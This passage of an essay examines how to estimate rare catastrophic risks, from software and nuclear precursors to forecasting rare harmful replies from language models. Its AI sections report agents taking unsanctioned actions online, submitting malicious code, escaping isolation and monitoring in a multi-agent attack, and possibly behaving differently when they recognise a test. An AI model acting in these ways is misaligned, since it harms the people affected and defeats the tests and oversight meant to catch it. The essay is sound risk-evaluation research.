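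But testing can't show that software meets the standard. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts out treating all failure rates as equally plausible. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, this observer should put the chance that it runs for another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.1%. An observer must see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, before expecting an even chance of a billion more. Testing 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years.

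An observer who starts with more faith in the software needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from that faith. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants to conclude from a test of only 1,000 hours that the software has an even chance of surviving a million hours. The observer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test.

A developer's good reputation doesn't help much either. If a method has produced adequate software in all n earlier projects, an observer with no prior opinion of it should put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 8%.

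Fixing a fault may introduce a worse one, so engineers can become confident in the repaired program only by running it for a long time without failure. AI developers regularly replace whole models, which is a much bigger change than a repair.

Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to design the larger system so that its safety doesn't depend on nearly perfect software. British guidelines for nuclear plants told analysts never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, engineers could test whether software met that limit by running about 30,000 demands without a failure. The plant would get the rest of its safety from separate protective systems.

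### How many miles without a death?

Driverless cars are an easier case, because fatal crashes are far more common than the failures aircraft designers worry about. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

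Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. From that record, we can conclude only that their death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 200 times the human rate.

Even for cars with half the human death rate, 275 million miles would probably not be enough, because they would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. If one death occurred, they would need about 435 million miles in total to establish the same bound. Kalra and Paddock estimate that developers would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the test fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing that cars with a death rate 20% below the human rate are safer. The same test for injuries would need 161 million miles, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

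Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, and a commercial fleet covers these distances much faster. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would reach 161 million miles in a year and a half and 275 million in two and a half years, but it would need about a century to reach 11 billion. A company with a fleet this size can therefore soon get good evidence about injuries and some about deaths, but it can't measure a modest improvement in the death rate.

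The comparison with human drivers also has to be fair. The human death rate includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile, and it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 as vehicles improved. A company that updates its self-driving software must also decide whether miles driven with older versions still count.

A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), who has worked on the same problem, objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's mileage, when the many precautions developers take before a car reaches the road are also evidence of its safety. But the contributor adds that if those precautions are counted, confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence the precautions justified beforehand.

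### Where you start matters

Bayesian statistics makes this dependence explicit. The analyst describes what they believed before seeing the data (the prior) and updates it. Suppose three people consider the yearly chance of some catastrophe. One treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and the others start with averages of 10% and 1%. Here are their beliefs after ten years without a catastrophe:

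| Average before | Average after ten years | 95% upper bound after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 8.3% | 24% |
| 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

A decade without a catastrophe halves the estimate of the person who started at 10% and barely changes that of the person who started at 1%. Their estimates still differ by a factor of more than five. (The prior density is proportional to (1 − p)^(b−1), with b equal to 1, 9 and 99. The average of p is 1/(b + 1) before the decade and 1/(b + 11) after it.)

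Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002) that analysts should use what they know instead of pretending to know nothing. In one of their examples, a new X-ray contrast agent caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, so a risk of 1.8% was implausible from the start. With a prior that has a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%, the upper bound falls to 0.11%.

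With that prior, the clean record also lowers the estimated average risk from 0.15% to 0.022%, a surprisingly large drop given that there would be a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients even if the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one. The estimate falls so far because the prior combines a large chance of almost no risk with a small chance of a high one, and the clean record mostly rules out the high one. People who agree on the average risk beforehand can still reach very different estimates, since a prior with the same average but the weight of 5,000 earlier patients would leave the estimate at 0.145%.

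Using the upper bound to be cautious can also backfire. A newborn tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 other babies had correctly tested negative. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate. Using that bound as the rate gives the baby a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3% using the average from Winkler and colleagues' own prior. Overestimating the false-positive rate makes the disorder look less likely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that when a calculation combines several probabilities, using the upper bound for each one makes the result more pessimistic than the analyst intended.

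### Catastrophes that would leave nobody to record them

Some catastrophes could not appear in our past, because we would not be here to observe them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic shadow* that observed frequencies therefore systematically underestimate how likely such catastrophes are.

In their main example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Imagine 1,100 such planets. After one period, 550 have had an eruption, and life has survived on 55 of them. Life also remains on the 550 planets that had no eruption. Only 55 of the 605 living planets, or one in 11, therefore have an eruption in their past, and the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times that rate.

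Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should correct their estimates upwards, because survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. Suppose half of all planets are violent, with a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption per period, and the rest are quiet, with a 1 in 11 chance. We live on one of them and find one eruption in 11 periods:

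- Life lasts 11 periods on 39% of quiet planets and 0.14% of violent ones, so survival favours a quiet planet by a factor of 281.
- Among planets where life survived, a record of exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as common on violent planets as on quiet ones.

Together, these leave odds of about 72 to 1 that our planet is quiet. Somebody who got one head in 11 flips of a coin would reach the same odds between a 1 in 11 chance of heads and a 1 in 2 chance. The effects always cancel in this way. If P is the chance of an eruption and Q the chance that life survives one, the probability of k survived eruptions in n periods is proportional to

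Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The factor Qᵏ is the same for every value of P, so it doesn't affect which value fits best.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history. The Martian would exist whatever happened here, so she could have observed any outcome, including human extinction, and she can estimate the eruption rate in the ordinary way. A human with the same facts should reach the same answer, because knowing "I am the human" adds no evidence about volcanoes.

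The remaining disagreement is about whether people can count their own existence as evidence. If we take as given that observers exist today, our past could not have included a fatal event, so we learn nothing from the absence of one. Thomas replies that we discovered from fossils and rocks how long life has lasted, and might have discovered something else about our origins. He expects some of his assumptions about how to reason from one's own existence to be controversial. But the essay *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* claims that there is no anthropic shadow under either of the main theories of such reasoning.

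I find Thomas's argument convincing for the supervolcano example. The dispute matters most for natural extinction risks, because humans have survived long enough to put a low upper limit on them. We have existed for about 200,000 years, so by the rule of three, the yearly chance of natural extinction is no more than about 1 in 67,000. If the anthropic shadow were real, we couldn't trust that limit.

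The anthropic shadow matters much less for smaller catastrophes. If an event kills 10% of people, a given person has a 90% chance of surviving it, so correcting for survival would raise the estimated rate by only about 11%. A $50 billion loss with no deaths would need no correction. The shadow also has little effect on the record of AI so far, because earlier systems probably could not have killed everyone.

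### What if the calculation is wrong?

When a clean record is too short, engineers often calculate the probability of failure from a model of the system instead. The model may be wrong, so the total probability has two parts:

P(failure) = P(failure | model right) × P(model right) + P(failure | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is 1%. The total chance is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would barely change the total. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this argument in 2010 about very small calculated risks in general.

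Littlewood and Strigini recommend estimating the chance that each important assumption holds. A cautious analyst can then assume that the system fails whenever an assumption is false. In the example, this gives a total chance of failure of about one in 1,000. That figure may be far too pessimistic, because a system can be safe even if the proof of its safety is wrong.

A second argument for safety helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Software engineers have tried something similar by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. Littlewood and Strigini report that this improves reliability, but much less than it would if the programs failed independently, partly because different teams make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Two safety analyses can likewise miss the same problem.

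An operating record is a more independent check because it doesn't rely on the model, but it can support only modest claims. If a system with a calculated failure rate of one per billion hours has run for a million hours without failing, the record bounds the rate at 3 per million hours. Only the calculation supports the remaining factor of 3,000.

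## Can tests on AI models forecast failures too rare to observe?

A developer can send a language model thousands of queries in an afternoon, whereas an aircraft's safety record grows only as fast as the aircraft flies. A model's responses are usually partly random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and answer it once. The developer can estimate how likely such a failure is by repeating the same query many times. An incident record can't provide that estimate because it shows only whether the failure happened.

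A developer who ignores this extra information is limited by the rule of three. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful reply, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or three million harmful replies in a billion queries. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a model is widely used.

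### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues asked five openly available, safety-trained models 313 harmful questions. They took a single reply to each question, using the model's most likely word at every step, and then drew 10,000 replies at random. Another language model judged which replies were harmful.

| Model | Questions with a harmful reply, one reply each | Questions with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
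| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful reply on each attempt, there is a 63% chance that at least one will appear in 10,000 attempts. The last column therefore doesn't mean that Llama-3.1-8B usually gives harmful replies.

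For the same reason, the results are sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the questions. Olmo appeared to fail on 17.9%, so the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of its replies. The judge's error rate could be higher for models that word their refusals differently.

### Importance sampling

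Drawing 10,000 replies to every question is expensive, and still too few to measure a chance of one in a million. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They draw replies from a modified version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the modification:

estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here x is a reply from the unsafe version, and h(x) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model gives that reply with probability p(x) and the unsafe version with probability q(x).

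Suppose the original model answers a question harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version once in 10. A sample of 500 replies from the original has about a 5% chance of including a harmful one, while 500 from the unsafe version will include about 50. If each of those harmful replies is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, it counts as a thousandth of a reply, and the original's estimated rate of harmful replies is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000.

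Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to match its estimates. But they could check this only for probabilities large enough to measure with 10,000 ordinary replies, and some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion. If the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harmful reply that the original model sometimes gives, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample won't reveal the error.

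*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another method that divides a rare event into more common steps. If one case in 100 reaches a first level of danger, one in 100 of those reaches a second, and one in 100 of those a third, the chance of reaching the third level is one in a million.

Even an accurate estimate applies only to one wording of a question. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful replies more likely. The estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question, it rose from 5 in a trillion with the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording.

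They then used the results for 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was probably an easy test, because they appear to have assigned individual rewordings at random, which would put rewordings of nearly every original question in both groups.

### Extending a line to larger deployments

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast the riskiest query in a deployment from a much smaller test. Most of them work at Anthropic. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and convert it into a score:

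score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, and any score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can never exceed 100%. Jones and colleagues assume that the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially when the score is high, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest test scores and extend it.

For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is about 1 in a million and the highest is about 1 in 10,000. A line through these two points gives the following forecast:

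| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (test) | 1 in a million | −2.63 |
| 1,000 (test) | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | −1.82 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | −1.41 |
| 1 million | 6.5% | −1.00 |
| 1 billion | 45% | 0.21 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest score by 0.41. If the developer had asked each query once, the model would probably have given no harmful reply, but the forecast is that a billion queries will include one that draws a harmful reply almost half the time.

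The developer can tell without the line that a billion queries would cause failures. A million of those queries would each have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, so we would expect at least 100 harmful replies from them. The line is more useful for smaller deployments, or for forecasting whether somebody will find a query that works reliably and can share it.

The reason for expecting a straight line is fairly weak. A straight line requires an exponential tail, which is only the middle case of the three that extreme-value theory allows. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with training, where a model's average error falls predictably with more computing power. Whether to trust the method therefore depends mostly on how well it forecasts in practice.

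### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main test concerned information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each one, fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the results for larger groups. They compared this with fitting a bell curve to all the test scores, which they call the log-normal method. The table gives the average error as a factor, converted from their logarithmic errors:

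| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability | 50-fold | 230-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The line did better on every measure, which suggests that ordinary queries are a poor guide to the riskiest ones.

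When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. Since the average error was about 50-fold, the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than 1,000-fold on average. Only 34% of forecasts were too low, so the method is biased upwards, though this is reassuring for safety.

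Most of this test measured the probability of one specific sentence containing the dangerous information. A model can give the same information in many other ways, so a smaller test searched whole replies for a key word. Its forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but they extended to at most 10,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by only about 15% on average, or 1.5-fold when the model had not preferred the bad option in any test. But the questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers warn that the answers may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

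None of the forecasts covered a deployment more than about 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because ten scores are too few to estimate the slope very precisely. Even if the tail is straight, the 95% margin of error for the slope is at least ±60%. In the example, this gives a range of 0.1% to 8% for the one-in-100,000 query and 3% to 84% for the one-in-a-billion query.

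### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of query

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically why these forecasts miss. They divide the error into three main parts:

- **Noise.** Both the test and the deployment are random samples. This makes forecasts too high on average, because the highest test scores tend to be rarer than the usual formula assumes, so the scores seem to rise too quickly. With ten scores and a deployment ten times the size of the test, the average forecast would be right for a deployment about 2.2 times as large as the real one.
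- **Curvature.** The true tail may not be straight. If it is lighter than exponential, the forecast is too high, and if it is heavier, the forecast is too low.
- **Missing kinds of query.** If one query in 10,000 belongs to an especially risky kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of them. A deployment of 100,000 would include about ten, and the forecast would be too low.

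More data reduces the noise, and a more flexible curve can reduce the error from curvature. But no curve fitted to test scores can account for a kind of query the test doesn't contain.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxic prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, using eleven models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the median forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend as models got larger.

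It isn't entirely fair to compare this with the results from Jones and colleagues, which look much better, because Schwarzer and Niekum report the deployment size with the largest underestimate for each model, and 44 prompts is a very small test. When they forecast for deployments ten times as large as the test, their average forecast on a similar measure for one of the models was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. The forecasts were also too high on average for several other measures, such as the length of replies.

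Real prompts are probably more varied too. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a substance from the same instructions, so a small test was less likely to miss an important kind of query. A developer can't assume that a forecast will be too high just because the forecasts in those experiments were.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Developers can change a model, which is impossible for somebody forecasting earthquakes. Schwarzer and Niekum used this to train models whose worst failures are easier to forecast:

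1. Split a large set of prompts at random into a small test group and a large group that represents deployment.
2. Use the test group to forecast the highest scores in the large group.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the forecast error, then repeat with new splits.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment, where the model had to keep a password secret, training without a safeguard reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of revealing the password from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk score.

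With this safeguard, the squared error on new passwords fell about 60-fold, so the error itself fell roughly eightfold. Ordinary safety training reduced the squared error less than sixfold. Both methods lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude, which matters more to a user than the forecast's accuracy.

Such numbers can be misleading. In the first attempts on toxic prompts, the forecasts improved in all 12 runs, but when Schwarzer and Niekum read replies from some of the trained models, most consisted of asterisks. They had penalised changes to the model's normal behaviour at the wrong point in the reply, so the penalty missed this change. They don't count these runs as evidence for their method.

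A gentler version kept the models working normally and roughly halved the forecast error for both passwords and toxic prompts. However, the tests used only new examples of the kinds of prompt in the training data. The method can prepare a model for kinds of rare prompt that the developer already has examples of, but there is no evidence yet that it helps with kinds nobody has thought to include.

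### Do small errors predict severe ones?

These forecasts predict how often a particular failure happens, whereas Heinrich's claim was about severity. In the closest direct test of that claim in language models, Wang tried to predict severe errors on hard questions from errors of all sizes on easy ones.

Wang set two standards for success in advance. The predicted and actual numbers of severe errors had to have a rank correlation of at least 0.75 across the 21 models, and the prediction had to be within a factor of 1.5 for at least 65% of them. The correlation was 0.44, and the prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four models (19%). With a slightly lower threshold for "severe", the correlation rose to 0.64, but the prediction was close for only one model.

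Errors on easy questions therefore gave some indication of which models would make more severe errors, but were a poor guide to how many. Similarly, past incidents at mines helped identify the more dangerous sites but did not provide a usable ratio.

On average, the ratio of small to severe errors was fairly stable between easy and hard questions. Each extra point of severity made errors about eight times rarer on easy questions and nine times rarer on hard ones. Individual models varied more. For a typical model, moving from easy to hard questions would change the ratio of severity 0.5 errors to severity 3 errors by a factor of about 3.5, though some of this is noise. So even an analyst who knew how many small errors a model made on hard questions could badly misestimate the number of severe ones.

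The study has serious weaknesses. Wang is an independent researcher who worked alone, and a language model wrote all the questions. The models' ratings of the errors agreed only moderately, and a manual check found that a third of the ratings of 2 were too severe. The scale stops at 4, so the study can't show whether some errors are thousands of times worse than others.

One of the main findings also depends on where the tail begins. When the cutoff was chosen separately for each model, larger models had heavier tails (a correlation of −0.56 between size and how quickly errors became rarer with severity). With a fixed cutoff of 1.5, the correlation was +0.84, meaning larger models had lighter tails. Wang argues that both results are real, because larger models make fewer small errors but a larger share of their remaining errors are severe. That is possible, but someone using only one of the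 cutoffs would have reached a much simpler conclusion.

### Test conditions and real use

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. This assumption can fail because attackers can change their approach after seeing how a model responds, and ordinary users find new uses for it. Comparing the two sets of queries may not reveal the difference. If one real query in a million is of a new and dangerous kind, it barely affects the overall statistics, but a deployment of ten million queries will include about ten of them.

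Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could keep updating the forecast with real queries while a model is in use. This would reveal changes in how people use the model, although a sudden change could cause harm before developers updated the forecast.

A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose it does something harmful once in 1,000 times in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises all of a million tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in a million, when the real rate is over 300 times higher. More such tests would lower the limit further, but the real rate would stay the same. Replaying real users' queries might make tests harder to recognise, but this would be difficult for agents whose actions have effects outside the conversation.

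Most of this research also measures single replies. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents that exchanged messages and worked together, so testing each agent separately could have missed it. The attack also happened during a test. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation to importance sampling partly because deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous, even in an evaluation.

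Finally, a harmful reply is not yet a harm in the world:

expected serious harms = queries × P(harmful reply) × P(serious harm | harmful reply)

Suppose a developer correctly forecasts 1,000 harmful replies a year. If one in 100 leads to serious harm, that means ten serious harms a year, but if one in a million does, it means one every 1,000 years. Sampling more replies can't narrow this range, because the share that leads to serious harm depends on what happens afterwards, such as whether the user has the skill and materials to act on the information and whether anybody stops them.

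## Can near misses and scenarios supply what counts cannot?

Nuclear regulators also have to estimate what share of failures would lead to serious harm. Operators of American reactors together report about three problems a week, and nearly all of them end safely. For the more worrying ones, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates the probability that the problem would have led to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to fail.

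The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts use an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and splits at each remaining barrier into one branch where the barrier works and one where it fails. They adjust a computer model of the plant to match what happened, then add up the probabilities of the branches that end in core damage.

Suppose a relief valve sticks open and cooling water escapes. The operators can close a backup valve, but they fail to do so one time in 10. If they don't close it, emergency pumps can replace the lost water, but the pumps fail one time in 100.

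| Operators close the backup valve | Emergency pumps work | Probability | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | – | 90% | Safe |
| No | Yes | 9.9% | Safe |
| No | No | 0.1% | Core damage |

This event scores 1 in 1,000. If plants have ten such events in a year, the expected number of accidents that year is 0.01, or one per century at that rate. A hundred sprained ankles would add nothing to that number, because they can't lead to core damage.

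Even a count of precursors can mislead, because real scores vary so much. For most events, the NRC counts a score of at least 1 in a million as a precursor. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, about 3% of the count, account for about 65% of the total risk.

The most dramatic events don't always score highest. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and took firefighters 41 minutes to put out, but it scored too low to count as a precursor. Six of the year's ten precursors were faults in emergency generators or their ventilation, and most of these faults lasted for months.

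### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a false signal closed a feedwater valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened nine times and then stuck open. The operators closed a backup valve in time to protect the core. The NRC's analysts later gave this event a score of 1 in 1,000.

On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators didn't realise this and left it open for more than two hours. They also cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water, and about half of the core melted.

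Davis-Besse was therefore an excellent warning, but its score would not have singled it out. The NRC calls an event a significant precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000, and it lists 28 from the start of 1973 until Three Mile Island. Of these, 22 scored higher than the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. Engineers could have learned more from the details of what went wrong there than from its score.

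The scores can still be added up and compared with what happened:

| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of scores | Core-damage accidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1973 to March 1979 | 28 | 0.91 | 1 |
| April 1979 to mid-2024 | 21 | 0.11 | 0 |

The match is good, but it is weak evidence that the scores are accurate. One accident would also be unsurprising if the true expected number in the first period had been 0.3 or 3. The early scores were also calculated after the accident. In 1978 a review group had recommended analysing precursors, but the NRC only set up the programme after Three Mile Island. Two events make up 0.7 of the 0.91. One was a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling and scored 0.4.

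According to NRC (1999), the agency's goal was no more than one significant precursor a year. A year with one event at the threshold would meet this goal, and so would a year with one event like the Browns Ferry fire, which was 400 times as dangerous.

### What the scores can miss

Multiplying 1 in 10 by 1 in 100 assumes that the two barriers fail independently. At Three Mile Island they didn't, because the same misunderstanding led the operators both to leave the valve open and to cut back the cooling. If half of the crews that miss an open valve also turn off the pumps, the score in the example is about 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000.

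Identical equipment can fail together too. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, either of two breakers should have been enough to shut down the reactor automatically, but the same mechanical fault jammed both. Both failed again three days later. If the breakers had failed independently, each one time in 1,000, both would have failed together once in a million attempts.

Analysts can also count the same risk twice. The NRC's models already include an allowance for equipment being out of service for maintenance, so an analyst who adds a particular maintenance period must remove that allowance. If two pumps are each broken for three months and the periods overlap by six weeks, the analyst also has to score the overlap separately, because the plant is much more vulnerable when both are out.

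A score also leaves out any path to an accident that isn't in the model. The NRC didn't add earthquakes to all its plant models until 2017, or high winds until 2020, and most of the models still don't include fires or floods inside the plant. Analysts judge fires and floods more roughly, which matters because the event with the highest score since 1973 is the Browns Ferry fire.

Scores can also be too high. The NRC's *Transmittal of Preliminary ASP Analysis of Palo Verde 2 Event*, a letter about a 1993 incident, warned that the basic models did not yet include some newer safety equipment and procedures. In a draft report on precursors from 1982 and 1983, the NRC said that later changes at the plants might have made such events much less likely or even impossible. An old score may therefore be a poor guide to the risk the same fault poses today.

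### Scoring an AI near miss

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during 122 test runs. One went no further because the maintainer of a software project rejected malicious code.

The 19 actions all happened in 10 runs, 8% of the total. It is better to count runs than actions, because several actions in one run probably have a common cause. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 4% to 15%. Even an exact rate would apply only to these tests.

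To score the rejected code as a precursor, an analyst would need the probability of each later step on the way to a catastrophe. Here are two sets of guesses, taking losses above $1 billion as the threshold:

| Step | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A maintainer accepts the code | 1% | 50% |
| It reaches many users before anybody removes it | 1% | 50% |
| It then causes losses above $1 billion | 1% | 10% |
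| Score | 1 in a million | 1 in 40 |

The scores differ by a factor of 25,000. By the NRC's standards, the rejected code could rank anywhere from barely a precursor to one of the most serious precursors on record.

The single rejection rules out only acceptance rates above 95%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Researchers could measure the rate with harmless code and maintainers who had agreed to take part, but they would need about 3,000 rejections in a row to show that it was below 1 in 1,000. Past attacks by human hackers could provide some evidence about the second step. The third step depends on what the code does and who installs it, so estimating its probability also requires estimating a heavy tail.

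An agent can also try repeatedly. If each maintainer has a 1% chance of accepting the code, an agent that approaches 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Nuclear event trees have no equivalent, because faulty valves don't search for the weakest barrier. The barriers also may not be independent. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's isolation of its agents failed and its monitoring did not catch them for days.

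The other 18 actions are even harder to score. Nuclear analysts have one main outcome to avoid and a detailed model of each plant. AI analysts have no agreed list of catastrophic outcomes, and nobody has a model showing which of these actions could lead to one.

### Starting from a written scenario

Dark speculation, the method that Carpenter and colleagues propose, doesn't need a near miss to start from. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The organisers combine these estimates with data on events that have already happened, publish the result, and commission another story. The total is

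expected yearly loss = sum over all scenarios of (events per year × average loss)

The idea comes from a terrorism insurance exercise in which the US government asks insurers how much they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The government specifies the street corner, the time and the wind. Insurers can estimate their losses reasonably well because they know which buildings and workers they cover in the area. But the exercise is mainly about losses, so it is a precedent for only half of the formula. No comparable records exist for estimating how often such a bomb would go off.

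For AI scenarios, estimates of both frequency and cost depend mostly on judgement. Carpenter and colleagues describe an AI-assisted nerve-agent attack on the New York subway in which 5,000 people ride in contaminated carriages. They don't estimate the frequency or cost of this or any other AI scenario. Suppose underwriters' estimates for one scenario ranged from once in 2,000 years to once in 20 years, and from $5 billion to $100 billion per event. The expected loss could then be from $2.5 million to $5 billion a year.

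Carpenter and colleagues prove that analysts who ignore imagined catastrophes underestimate the risk. If such catastrophes cost an expected $100 million a year, and an analyst's estimate already covers 30% of that, the estimate is $70 million too low. But the proof measures this error against the underwriters' figures, so it can't show that those figures are right.

They acknowledge that there is "no reality check" on imagined losses. They allow for errors in the loss estimates but assume that the errors average out to zero, which is unlikely when estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten. If one underwriter's estimate is ten times the true loss and another's is a tenth of it, their average is about five times the true loss. The model also requires the average loss to be finite, which rules out the heaviest tails.

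Detail also makes a scenario's frequency hard to estimate. The chance of a bomb on that corner at 11 a.m. on that day is practically zero. To get a useful frequency, underwriters have to decide which similar events the story represents, such as any radioactive bomb in Atlanta or any in the United States. If another story covers some of the same events, adding the two frequencies counts those events twice.

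Carpenter and colleagues claim that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. This is true only if the new estimates aren't so inflated that they move the total further from the truth. Carpenter and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest separating the scenario writers from the underwriters, who could assign a very low probability to a frightening story. That seems sensible, but the underwriters would read the same vivid account, and nobody has tested whether it would inflate their estimates. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether the method is useful is to try it.

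Scenarios can show where to intervene even if nobody can estimate their probability. The subway story suggests monitoring AI systems for requests to design poisons and checking laboratories when such a request appears. Near misses can also replace some of the guesses about probability. If a scenario begins with an agent submitting malicious code, tests can help estimate how often that happens, and the underwriters only have to judge how likely the later steps are.

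### Rules that wait for harm

Precursor analysis works only if somebody reports the precursors. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue that current AI laws will miss many of them because most reporting duties apply only after confirmed harm. On their reading, all four kinds of serious incident in the EU AI Act require harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model must be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls is the only incident that must be reported under SB 53 even if no harm results.

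If the NRC had required reports only after core damage, it would have heard about Three Mile Island but none of the 49 significant precursors since 1973. Similarly, an AI agent whose malicious code was rejected might cause no harm, so its developer might not have to report the attempt.

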